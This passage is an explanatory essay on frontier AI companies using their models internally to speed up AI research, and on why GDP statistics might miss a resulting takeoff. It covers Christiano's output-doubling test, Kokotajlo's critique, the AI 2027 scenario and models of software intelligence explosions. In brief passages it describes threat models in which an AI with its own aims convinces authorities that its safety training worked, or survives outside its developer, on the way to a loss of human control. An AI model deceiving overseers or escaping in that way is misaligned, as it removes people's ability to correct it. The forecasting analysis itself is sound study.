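# AI Used Inside AI Companies to Speed Up Research, and Why Economic Statistics May Miss It

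## What the scenario says and the terms it uses

Leading AI companies sell access to their models and also use them in the research that leads to their next models. In that research, a model writes code, runs experiments and analyses results for the company's own staff, and no customer pays for the work. Some forecasters expect this internal use to grow at the expense of customer use, until AI improves very quickly inside a few companies while their sales and the output of the wider economy change far less. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period, would then give little warning of a sudden rise in what AI can do.

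Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one example. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on making later models more capable. The statistician Olle Häggström quotes the pledge in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) and thinks two weeks is far too short to matter. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Under these two policies, a new Claude model can start helping to build its successor on the fifteenth day, before the general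 public can pay to use it.

### Compute, inference and internal deployment

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well, usually over weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Inference means running the finished model to produce something, such as an answer or a working program. Both use compute, which means either the processing that AI chips do or the stock of chips that can do it. Chip time spent on one job can't be used for another, so a frontier developer (a company training models at or near the highest capability of the day) has to divide its compute between customers and research.

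AI developers can use inference for their own research as well as to serve customers. For example, a developer might run a thousand copies of its own model as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, to look for better training methods. All of that is inference, but no customer sees it. The copies may also write synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model produces for training later models. The term research compute covers these uses along with ordinary experiments and training runs. Two developers could therefore own the same chips, split them identically between training and inference, and still sell very different amounts of inference.

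Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before release or instead of it. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary on the European Union's AI law, notes that a model can be kept in-house temporarily or for its whole life. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Internal deployment also includes many uses that have no bearing on future models, such as work by a company's lawyers and personnel department. AI research automation is a narrower activity, in which AI systems do work that human AI researchers and engineers would otherwise do. It ranges from small self-contained tasks to running large parts of a developer's work with little human involvement, which was still in the future when Pistillo wrote in May 2026.

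People in the field use "recursive self-improvement" to mean a cycle in which a better model does better research, which in turn produces a better model. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, and that the main cause was AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

### The output-doubling test

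Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from economically useful to far beyond human ability. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These labels don't specify when a takeoff begins or ends, so people can disagree about which label fits the same events.

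In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a criterion for classifying takeoff as slow or fast using economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise, a one-year doubling means takeoff is fast. Christiano added that in a slow takeoff an eight-year doubling would also precede a two-year doubling. World output is the combined GDP of all countries, adjusted for inflation, which many writers call gross world product. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) interprets the condition strictly, requiring the longer doubling to finish before the shorter one starts.

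An economy that doubles in *n* years at a steady pace grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, which gives the following rates.

| Time for output to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| about 23 years | 3.1% |

The bottom row roughly matches the world economy's current growth. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates 2025 growth at 3.5% and in October forecast 3.1% for 2026. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* had forecast 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. Four years of 3.1% growth would add about 13% to world output, compared with 100% in a "slow" takeoff.

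The word "slow" is misleading, because a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the fastest economic growth in history, at about six times the current rate. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says that newcomers take "slow" to mean "taking many years", when the intended meaning is closer to "smooth", and a smooth takeoff might well finish sooner.

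GDP can serve as a measure of takeoff speed because AI far beyond human ability would raise output enormously once it was in use throughout the economy. A doubling of output within one year is a reasonable marker of its arrival. Weaker systems come first. If businesses adopt them as they appear, output climbs steeply before that marker, and the four-year doubling covers a period in which everybody could see that something very large was under way. If capability jumps too quickly for businesses to adopt the weaker systems, or they never put them to use for some other reason, annual growth goes from about 3% to 100% with little in between.

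The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates the condition with an example. It assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that doubling, AI output was 1/81 and the total was barely above 1. The rise from there to 2 falls just short of a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

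If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling comes much earlier in AI's rise, when AI output goes from 1/8 to 1.25 and the total from 1.125 to 2.25. The total has grown by only about a quarter over the preceding four years, even with human output rising 3% a year, so this takeoff is fast. Under these assumptions, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoffs is close to a tripling of AI output each year.

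"AI output" in this sum means what AI contributes to the goods and services counted in world output, not what AI is able to do. A model used to develop its successor contributes little to the sum, however capable it is. If a developer held back several generations of models and then released the latest, AI output would jump from almost nothing even if capability had risen steadily. Smooth technical progress would then count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion.

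A fast takeoff would have few precedents. AI Impacts examined estimates of world output going back to prehistory and found only two apparent cases in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period up to four times as long. One was between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, and the other was between 10,000 and 4,000 BC and seems to coincide with the start of farming. Data for those millennia are sparse, and the earlier case is especially uncertain, but the estimates contain no comparable case in the last five thousand years.

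Daniel Kokotajlo objects to this criterion in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, arguing that humanity could lose control of its future before growth picks up at all. A shorter post, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, raises the possibility that governments keep AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine, in which case very strong AI tools could exist without making everybody rich. Flat GDP could therefore result from government restrictions rather than from companies keeping their models to themselves.

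### Three versions of the scenario

Different versions of the claim that a takeoff might not show up in GDP need different evidence. They differ on whether customers get the best models, and on whether statisticians would notice the takeoff if customers did get them.

In the strong version, developers withhold their best models and their revenue stays small. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, describes something close to this in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). He worries that the leading companies will stop releasing anything nearly as capable as the models that do their research. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that people in and around both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, which falls short of a policy of doing so.

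World output is more than 100 trillion dollars a year, so AI sales would have to rise by over a trillion dollars in a single year to add one percentage point to world growth directly, even if every dollar counted as new output. A developer's revenue could be enormous by business standards and still hardly show in world growth. In the strong version of the scenario, "small" revenue therefore has to mean small compared with what the developer could earn by selling its best model. Evidence for this version would be a developer that keeps its best models from customers over several generations, gives customers a shrinking share of its compute, and sees sales stall while its internal models keep improving. Fast-growing sales of models close to the best would count against it, as would proof that developers cannot pay for their chips without such sales.

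In the milder, lagged version, the company uses its best model internally first, and customers buy a weaker one, or the same one later. Revenue can grow quickly the whole time. The importance of the delay depends on how much capability improves during it, and Patel points out that a delay of the same length covers more improvement as progress speeds up. If research ran at ten times its earlier pace, a six-month delay would contain five years of progress at the old rate.

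The main evidence on the lagged version would be the dates of a model's first internal use and its release, along with any measurements of how much better the internal model is than the one on sale. A wide and growing gap in capability would support this version, while full-strength releases within days of first internal use would count against it. A steady gap of a few months at an ordinary pace of progress would be weak support at best, because businesses would get each improvement only a little late, and GDP would still serve as a warning after a similarly short delay.

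In the unmeasured version, customers do get the capability and sales grow, but the statistics miss most of the gain. Suppose a firm spends 1,000 dollars on AI this year and the same amount next year, but gets ten times as much work the second time. Whether the statistics show growth depends on the deflator, the price index used to convert spending into real quantities. They show a tenfold rise in real purchases if the index records the fall in price, and no rise if the index misses it. The rules for work that a company does for its own use create a separate gap.

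The unmeasured version does not require secrecy, because anyone can buy the models and test them. To support it, estimates of AI output adjusted for quality and price would have to rise much faster than the official figures and be large enough to matter relative to the whole economy. If careful adjustment barely changed the growth estimate, the official figures would be roughly right, and it would be sensible to conclude that capable AI had not yet produced very much.

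A single developer cannot fit the strong and lagged versions at the same time, but it could move from the lagged version to the strong one by lengthening its delays and letting sales shrink. The lagged and unmeasured versions can both be true if customers get weaker models late and statisticians undercount what those models do.

World growth of about 3% fits all three versions, but it also fits a world in which AI has had little economic effect so far. AI does already influence the figure, since ABC News reports the IMF's view that the AI boom is offsetting damage from much higher oil and gas prices. A complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling would count against all three versions, because GDP data would then have provided a warning in time.

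## Forecasts in which AI progress stays inside the developer

Some forecasters expect no advance warning from GDP. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the decisive events in AI could come before growth picks up, and in 2025 he and four co-authors published a month-by-month scenario in which a company keeps its best models for its own research. By contrast, in Tom Davidson's 2023 model and Christiano's account of takeoff, the rest of the economy plays a much larger role before takeoff ends.

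### Kokotajlo's reasons for distrusting GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo asks when the "point of no return" will come, the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would cause both this and faster economic growth, but the two may require different capabilities and may follow them after different delays. Kokotajlo therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects them to happen together. He accepts that growth could speed up first, even years earlier.

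Several of Kokotajlo's reasons concern what the AI has to be able to do. The skills that win political or military contests may be easier to develop than those that speed up a whole economy. AI also has to be cheaper than human workers before it can take over many jobs, whereas a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to steer a political faction. An AI with aims of its own might only have to persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked, when many respected people already thought so. A company or government that dismissed the risk could use weaker AI to win the same argument. AI persuasion could also damage public debate enough to stop people from solving safety problems together. Causing a catastrophe may simply be easier than raising growth, which Kokotajlo thought nobody could do in 2020, though he thought dozens of actors could already cause a catastrophe.

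AI's economic effects may also be delayed because companies need years to design new products and robots, test them and build the factories, and regulation and established competitors add to the delay. By comparison, Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. If the important AI skills all arrive close together, AI could go from useless, to able but expensive, to cheap and excellent before businesses have reorganised around it. Kokotajlo also describes a "sonic boom" in research tools, in which each generation of tools helps to build the next so quickly that far more dangerous systems exist by the time the first economically important ones have lifted growth above 3%.

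Only one item on Kokotajlo's list requires anyone to withhold AI. In a cold war between superpowers, most of the best AI research might not be for sale, and growth would stay low because countries were hoarding the technology. He was describing states, but companies could hoard it in the same way. Everything else on the list could happen even if every model were on sale to the public, so proof that developers release their models promptly would answer only a small part of his argument.

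Economic growth can be a misleading measure of takeoff speed in either direction. In one of Kokotajlo's stories, weaker AI systems are already very profitable and everyone is alarmed, but adoption takes years, and world growth then jumps from 3% to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. In another, a government and a technology company build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It overcomes its opponents quickly but is too expensive to change the economy much, so output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Christiano's output-doubling test would classify the first story as a fast takeoff and the second as a slow one, but Kokotajlo thinks the reverse is true in the sense that matters.

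His historical precedent is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on the path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth didn't accelerate much until around 1850. One commenter replied that the leading country's GDP is a better measure than world output. A world total adds the conquerors' gains to the losses of the people they conquered, so it can stay flat during an enormous shift in power. With AI, too, a world total can obscure a national change. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so a boom that added four percentage points to American growth would add only about one to world growth. But national figures don't help if the leading developer sells little of what it builds.

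The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published a version of Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* with answers to three objections. The first is that any measure is imperfect and GDP is at least concrete. Kokotajlo replies that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one. The second is a suggestion to watch the market value of leading AI companies instead, which he readily accepts. The third is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be disastrous, so some economic gain should come first. Kokotajlo replies that AI might have to automate about 30% of human tasks before growth accelerated, and by then it could probably do at least one of the disastrous things. This reply depends on the 30% figure, which is a guess. If automating 5% of tasks were enough to accelerate growth, the warning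 would come much earlier.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turns the general worry into a story with dates and figures. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors start three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its models above all to be good at AI research and always uses them internally first.

| Date in the scenario | Best internal model | Best OpenBrain model on sale | Speed of software progress |
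|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Agent-0, then Agent-1 | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 10 times |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | 50 times |

The last column compares progress in algorithms with what OpenBrain would have achieved without AI help. At ten times normal speed, a month of work brings ten months of progress. But better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from extra compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate. Making algorithms progress ten times as fast therefore makes AI improve about five times as fast overall. Experiments are the main constraint, and in June 2027 OpenBrain uses 25% of its compute for them and 6% to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3.

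OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026 because competitors have caught up with its previous public model. Late that year it adds Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much. It then withholds Agent-2, officially because the model could help hackers and might be able to survive on its own outside the company, but also because OpenBrain wants to concentrate on research. Agent-3 stays in-house too. In July 2027 rival companies release models close to what OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, a weaker and much cheaper version that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. The public learns about Agent-4 in October from a leak to a newspaper.

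In the scenario, OpenBrain has revenue of 35 billion dollars in 2026, about 0.03% of world output, and spends 40 billion on compute. The AI compute in use worldwide has cost about a trillion dollars, a fifth of which was spent on OpenBrain's, and the stock market rises 30% that year. The scenario gives no GDP figures up to October 2027, but the timing of its AI releases limits how much of the AI progress could show up in GDP by then. Customers get nothing better than Agent-1 until July 2027, when new software companies multiply and firms nearly stop hiring programmers. The first US estimate of GDP for that quarter comes out at the end of October. By then OpenBrain has had Agent-4 for over a month, and AI far beyond human ability is due in December.

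OpenBrain begins in the lagged version of the scenario, comes close to the strong version in the first half of 2027, and moves partway back in July. Its customers wait about four months for a weaker form of Agent-3. At four to ten times normal speed, OpenBrain makes 16 to 40 months of ordinary software progress in that time. The story relies on OpenBrain's lead. If a competitor had been selling a model as good as Agent-2 in February 2027, OpenBrain would have had the same reason to release its own model that it had in early 2026 and July 2027.

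### How the scenario has fared

AI Futures Project has scored its scenario against events and revised the dates several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was an exception, with OpenAI earning at an annual rate of about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The speed-up of research was behind schedule, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. The group also found the leading American developers within about two months of each other, a much closer race than in the scenario.

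*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches that milestone when a developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the real pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

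They also began to use revenue as one way to forecast the milestone. The leading developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score, and they extended that relationship forward. They acknowledge that this method ignores changes in how much compute a developer uses to serve customers. If a developer stopped selling its best models, its revenue would fall behind their capability, and the forecast date would be too late.

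The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that the use of AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI speeds up software research by about 1.9 times at the end of 2026, which is roughly 1.45 times overall because software is only half of progress. The 1.7 figure put reality five months ahead of that scenario.

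All of the forecasters behind the November revision now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. They put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. The METR estimate was their biggest reason for changing their minds. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such an acceleration by November less than a 4% chance. Their assessment moved from a third slower than the scenario to five months ahead of it within one year, which shows how sensitive these dates are to a few uncertain measurements.

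Others are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below one half. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an explosion in AI research producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%.

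None of this scoring tests the part of the scenario most relevant here, in which OpenBrain withholds its best models. OpenBrain sells its best model for most of 2026, so the scenario predicts strong revenue growth in that period. It first withholds a whole generation of models in January 2027, a month from now. The introduction to a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Mind the Gaps* (2026), describes a widening gap during 2026 between the most advanced private models and the public ones. This matches the direction of the scenario, but the scenario also requires the gap to last while competitors are close behind.

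### Davidson's model, in which the whole economy takes part

Tom Davidson's report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) uses a different measure, the time it will take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. "Readily" means that a business could profitably hand the task to AI after at most about a year of adapting the software and its own working methods.

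The main quantity in the model is effective compute, the compute used for a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that going from 20% to 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. Developers increase it by spending more, buying better chips and improving their algorithms. As AI improves, it speeds up all three by producing ordinary goods and services, which leaves more money to invest, and by doing part of the research on chips and algorithms. The median result is a takeoff of about three years, which requires effective compute to grow more than twentyfold a year.

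In the basic model, AI is used throughout the economy as soon as it is capable enough, so research automation and wider automation advance together. Wider automation would lag behind if a developer kept its models to itself, or if businesses were slow to adopt models that were already on sale.

A rough calculation estimates how much GDP would rise if businesses did adopt AI at once. Suppose that cognitive work earns a third of world income, that AI does 20% of it at negligible cost, and that people move to the remaining 80%. The total amount of cognitive work rises by 25%, and with a standard production function world output rises by about 8%. That would be easy to see in an economy that normally grows 3% a year, but it is far short of a doubling, which on the same assumptions comes only when AI does seven-eighths of all cognitive tasks. Even without secrecy or delay, much of the rise in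 GDP would come late in the takeoff, though a boom would be visible a couple of years before the end.

The gap between research and the rest of the economy widens if software improvements alone can keep AI progress accelerating, without new chip factories or much more investment. Lifland and colleagues cite a later, simpler model by Davidson that makes this assumption and predicts AI far beyond human ability in about a year. Whether the assumption holds depends on how quickly research ideas become harder to find.

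### Christiano's reply

Christiano's 2018 argument for a slow takeoff is that before anybody builds AI that can transform the economy, somebody will build AI that is slightly worse. That AI will also be extremely valuable, so people will pay to build and sell it, and the economy will already be growing extraordinarily fast when the more powerful AI arrives. In a later note on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo adds that Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Companies could then put each generation to work in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change his position.

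The argument against a developer keeping its best model to itself rests on competition. If a model could bring in hundreds of billions of dollars in sales, any rival able to build a similar one has a reason to sell it, and the two-month gap between American developers leaves little time to hoard it. This is a serious problem for the strong version of the scenario but less so for the lagged version, since even a two-month delay matters when research is fast. Competition also doesn't make hospitals, banks and factories reorganise faster. Christiano's argument depends on businesses adopting each generation of models before the next one overtakes it, and rapid research makes that harder.

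Christiano now gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). On that path, the takeoff would probably count as fast by his own criterion. Given the IMF's figures for 2025 and 2026, world output would have to grow by about 37% in each of 2027 and 2028 to double over the four years to the end of 2028. Without that growth, a one-year doubling that began in January 2029 would come before any four-year doubling.

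### A year before takeoff

The table compares what someone watching economic data would see a year before the decisive step in each forecast. Only *AI 2027* gives figures for that date, and the other rows follow from the arguments above.

| Forecast and decisive step | GDP | Developers' revenue | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2020: point of no return | Near its usual growth in most of his cases | High if weaker AI sells well, low if countries hoard it | Market value of AI companies is a better guide than GDP |
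| *AI 2027*: AI far beyond human ability, December 2027 | No figure, and little reason for a jump | 35 billion dollars in 2026 at the leading developer | About a trillion dollars of AI compute in use worldwide |
| Davidson, 2023: AI able to do all cognitive tasks | Clear boom if businesses adopt quickly, little change if they do not | Very high if developers sell what they build | Rising steeply |
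| Christiano, 2018: start of the first one-year doubling | Most of the way through a doubling, with growth of 19% or more | Very high | Very high |

Heavy investment is consistent with every forecast in the table, so it can be evidence that a takeoff is possible, but not evidence for any particular kind. GDP distinguishes the forecasts best. World GDP growth of about 3% at the end of 2026 is compatible with a 2027 takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, but not with one that fits Christiano's 2018 description.

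Revenue is harder to interpret. In their November interview, Patel and Christiano discussed why revenue growth was slowing when METR had found AI progress doubling. That pattern could arise because developers kept their best models for research, or from an ordinary slowdown after unusually fast growth. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead already expected that growth to slow soon, and their median estimate for current growth was five to seven times a year.

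## How AI speeds up the research that improves it

The forecasts of a takeoff in 2027 depend on a feedback loop inside the company developing the AI. AI agents help find better ways of building AI, so the next model needs less compute for the same ability. The company can then run more agents, or more capable ones, on the chips it already has, and those agents do more research. The loop may speed up or slow down with each turn, depending on how quickly good ideas become harder to find and how much compute is needed to test them.

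### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computing systems and oversee training, while researchers decide what to try. AI has gone further in engineering. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, quotes OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex. Anthropic's staff likewise widely used the Mythos model during the later stages of its own development.

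Research agents take on more of the research cycle. If a team wants a training method that wastes less compute, an agent can propose a change, write the code, train small models with and without it, compare their scores and decide whether to run a larger test. It can also write or select synthetic data for the next training run. Deciding what to test is harder to hand over than coding, because a poor choice uses chip time that could have gone to a better idea. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

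When a change works, the developer needs less compute for a given result. OpenAI found that the best image-recognition methods of 2017 needed one-eighteenth as much compute to run as those of 2012 at the same accuracy, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, cites that result and estimates that by early 2025 the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. It contains the most detailed public argument that the loop could keep accelerating without new chips.

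A developer can use such a saving for a larger model or for more copies of the current one. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. The number rises as models grow. Under a widely used rule for sizing language models, a developer with 100 times as much training compute should build a model only ten times as large. Each copy then needs about ten times as much compute to run, so the chips that trained the new model can run ten times as many copies as before.

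However, a copy may do much less work than a researcher in the same time. The first AI able to do all the work might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until efficiency gains reduced the computing needed.

People also limit the pace as long as they direct and check the work. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up human researchers, then handles parts of a project alone, and finally runs whole research cycles. One professor expected that "the human will become the bottleneck" at the last stage and that companies would try to remove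 people from the process. Academics were more doubtful than company researchers that explosive growth would follow.

### When each improvement comes faster than the last

Eth and Davidson start their model when AI can do all AI research without people, and hold the number of chips fixed from then on. They introduce it with an imaginary agent that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two agents.

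The loop accelerates when the research needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the number of agents doubles each time. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, because the easy ideas have gone. Two agents need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four agents need four and a half months, so progress slows down despite the extra agents. If the next doubling instead takes only three papers, two agents finish them in a month and a half. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but if the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, every doubling is quicker than the one before.

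The measure of this is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all relevant research ever done) doubles once. If *r* is 2, doubling that effort makes the software four times as efficient. Eth and Davidson also count improvements in ability. They treat software as having doubled when AI's total intellectual output rises as much as it would from running twice as many copies.

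One doubling of efficiency requires 1/*r* doublings of cumulative effort, so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the previous one. But after each doubling, the agents do research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*), times as long as the last. The table applies this formula to a case where the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) |
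|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 4½ years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | about 6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | under 3 months |

At *r* = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a little over nine months. That cannot happen, because software can only make a fixed set of chips so efficient, and *r* would fall towards zero as software approached that limit. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Eth and Davidson argue that it is unlikely to lie just above human ability, partly because developers will probably train such AI with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood.

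A developer can spend the same amount in every row of the table. It owns the same chips throughout, and its bills for power and staff can stay the same. If it keeps all the new software for research, it also has nothing extra to sell. A thousandfold improvement could therefore happen without changing any of the purchases or sales that make up GDP.

The loop could still be dangerous with *r* below 1, because software could improve a great deal before progress slowed. If *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months. Eth and Davidson calculate that an *r* of 0.9 with a first doubling of three days would produce about 30 doublings in the first year, or five years of progress at the 2025 rate. Over such short periods, the starting speed can matter as much as *r*. Developers would also keep adding chips, so progress might not slow as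 it does in the model.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work by comparing past gains in software with the growth of human research effort. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. Eth and Davidson report that Epoch's central estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. In other areas, its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for how much data a system needs when it learns by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle.

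Eth and Davidson adjust these figures upwards because improvements made after a model's main training multiply the gains from better training methods, and because measures of efficiency don't count new abilities. They think each adjustment could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Their best guess is that *r* is between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

The evidence for an *r* above 1 is weak. The image-recognition range includes values above and below 1, and the upward adjustments are judgements, not measurements. A count of authors is a poor measure of effort if the average author has become more or less productive. Epoch measured the compute needed to train a model, but the number of agents depends on the compute needed to run one. The two fell at similar rates in OpenAI's image-recognition data, however. Researchers also gained compute throughout the period. If larger experiments produced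 some of the progress that the calculation credits to extra researchers, the true return on research labour is lower than estimated.

Later work has not provided an independent check. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden model the process in more detail, including the initial jump in speed and the distance to the limits of software. But they rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues as Eth and Davidson do.

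### Experiments need compute

The strongest reason to doubt the simple model is that researchers usually have to train AI models to find out whether an idea works, and training takes compute. If a company ran a thousand times as many agents on the same chips, each agent would have a thousandth as much compute for tests, even before counting the chips needed to run the agents.

The simple model's result changes considerably if research depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, in the form economists call Cobb–Douglas, so that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling the agents without adding compute then raises the pace by 41%, not 100%. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last, so the loop accelerates only if *r* is above 2. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the last, compared with 0.89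 times in the simple model, so progress slows. Matching that 0.89 would require an *r* of 3.

Under Cobb–Douglas, enough extra labour can still make up for any shortage of compute. Whether that is realistic depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, agents can increasingly do without experiments, for example by reasoning instead. If it is below 1, the amount of compute limits the pace of research, however much labour is added. If labour and compute start out equally important and the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited labour can at most double the pace. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour doesn't increase the pace at all.

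Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline calculation used each company's unadjusted research compute and gave an elasticity well above 1, which would let the loop continue on a fixed supply of chips. Their second calculation accounted for the growth of the best models, which means a full-scale experiment needs more compute each year. It gave an elasticity close to zero, in which case a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration almost immediately. Four companies over a decade provide too little data to choose between the two results, and none of those companies had anything like a workforce of AI systems doing research at the time.

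The disagreement is about how much developers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson answer the objection by arguing that better algorithms have historically also reduced the number of chips that experiments need. If doubling software efficiency lets a developer run an equally informative experiment on half the chips, the useful supply of experiments doubles along with the supply of agents, and the threshold for *r* returns to 1. This reply fails to the extent that ideas have to be tested at close to full scale. If a test must use a tenth of a developer's fixed stock of chips, the developer can run at most ten such tests at once, however efficient its software becomes.

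Training time is a related obstacle, because a new generation of models can take months to train. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to shorten training runs too. But a developer that used a gain this way would give up the more capable model it could have trained in the original time.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how far one company has automated its research. In its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed tracking AI's part in AI research, the oversight of its agents and the uses of its compute. Campbell (2026) reported the main result in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

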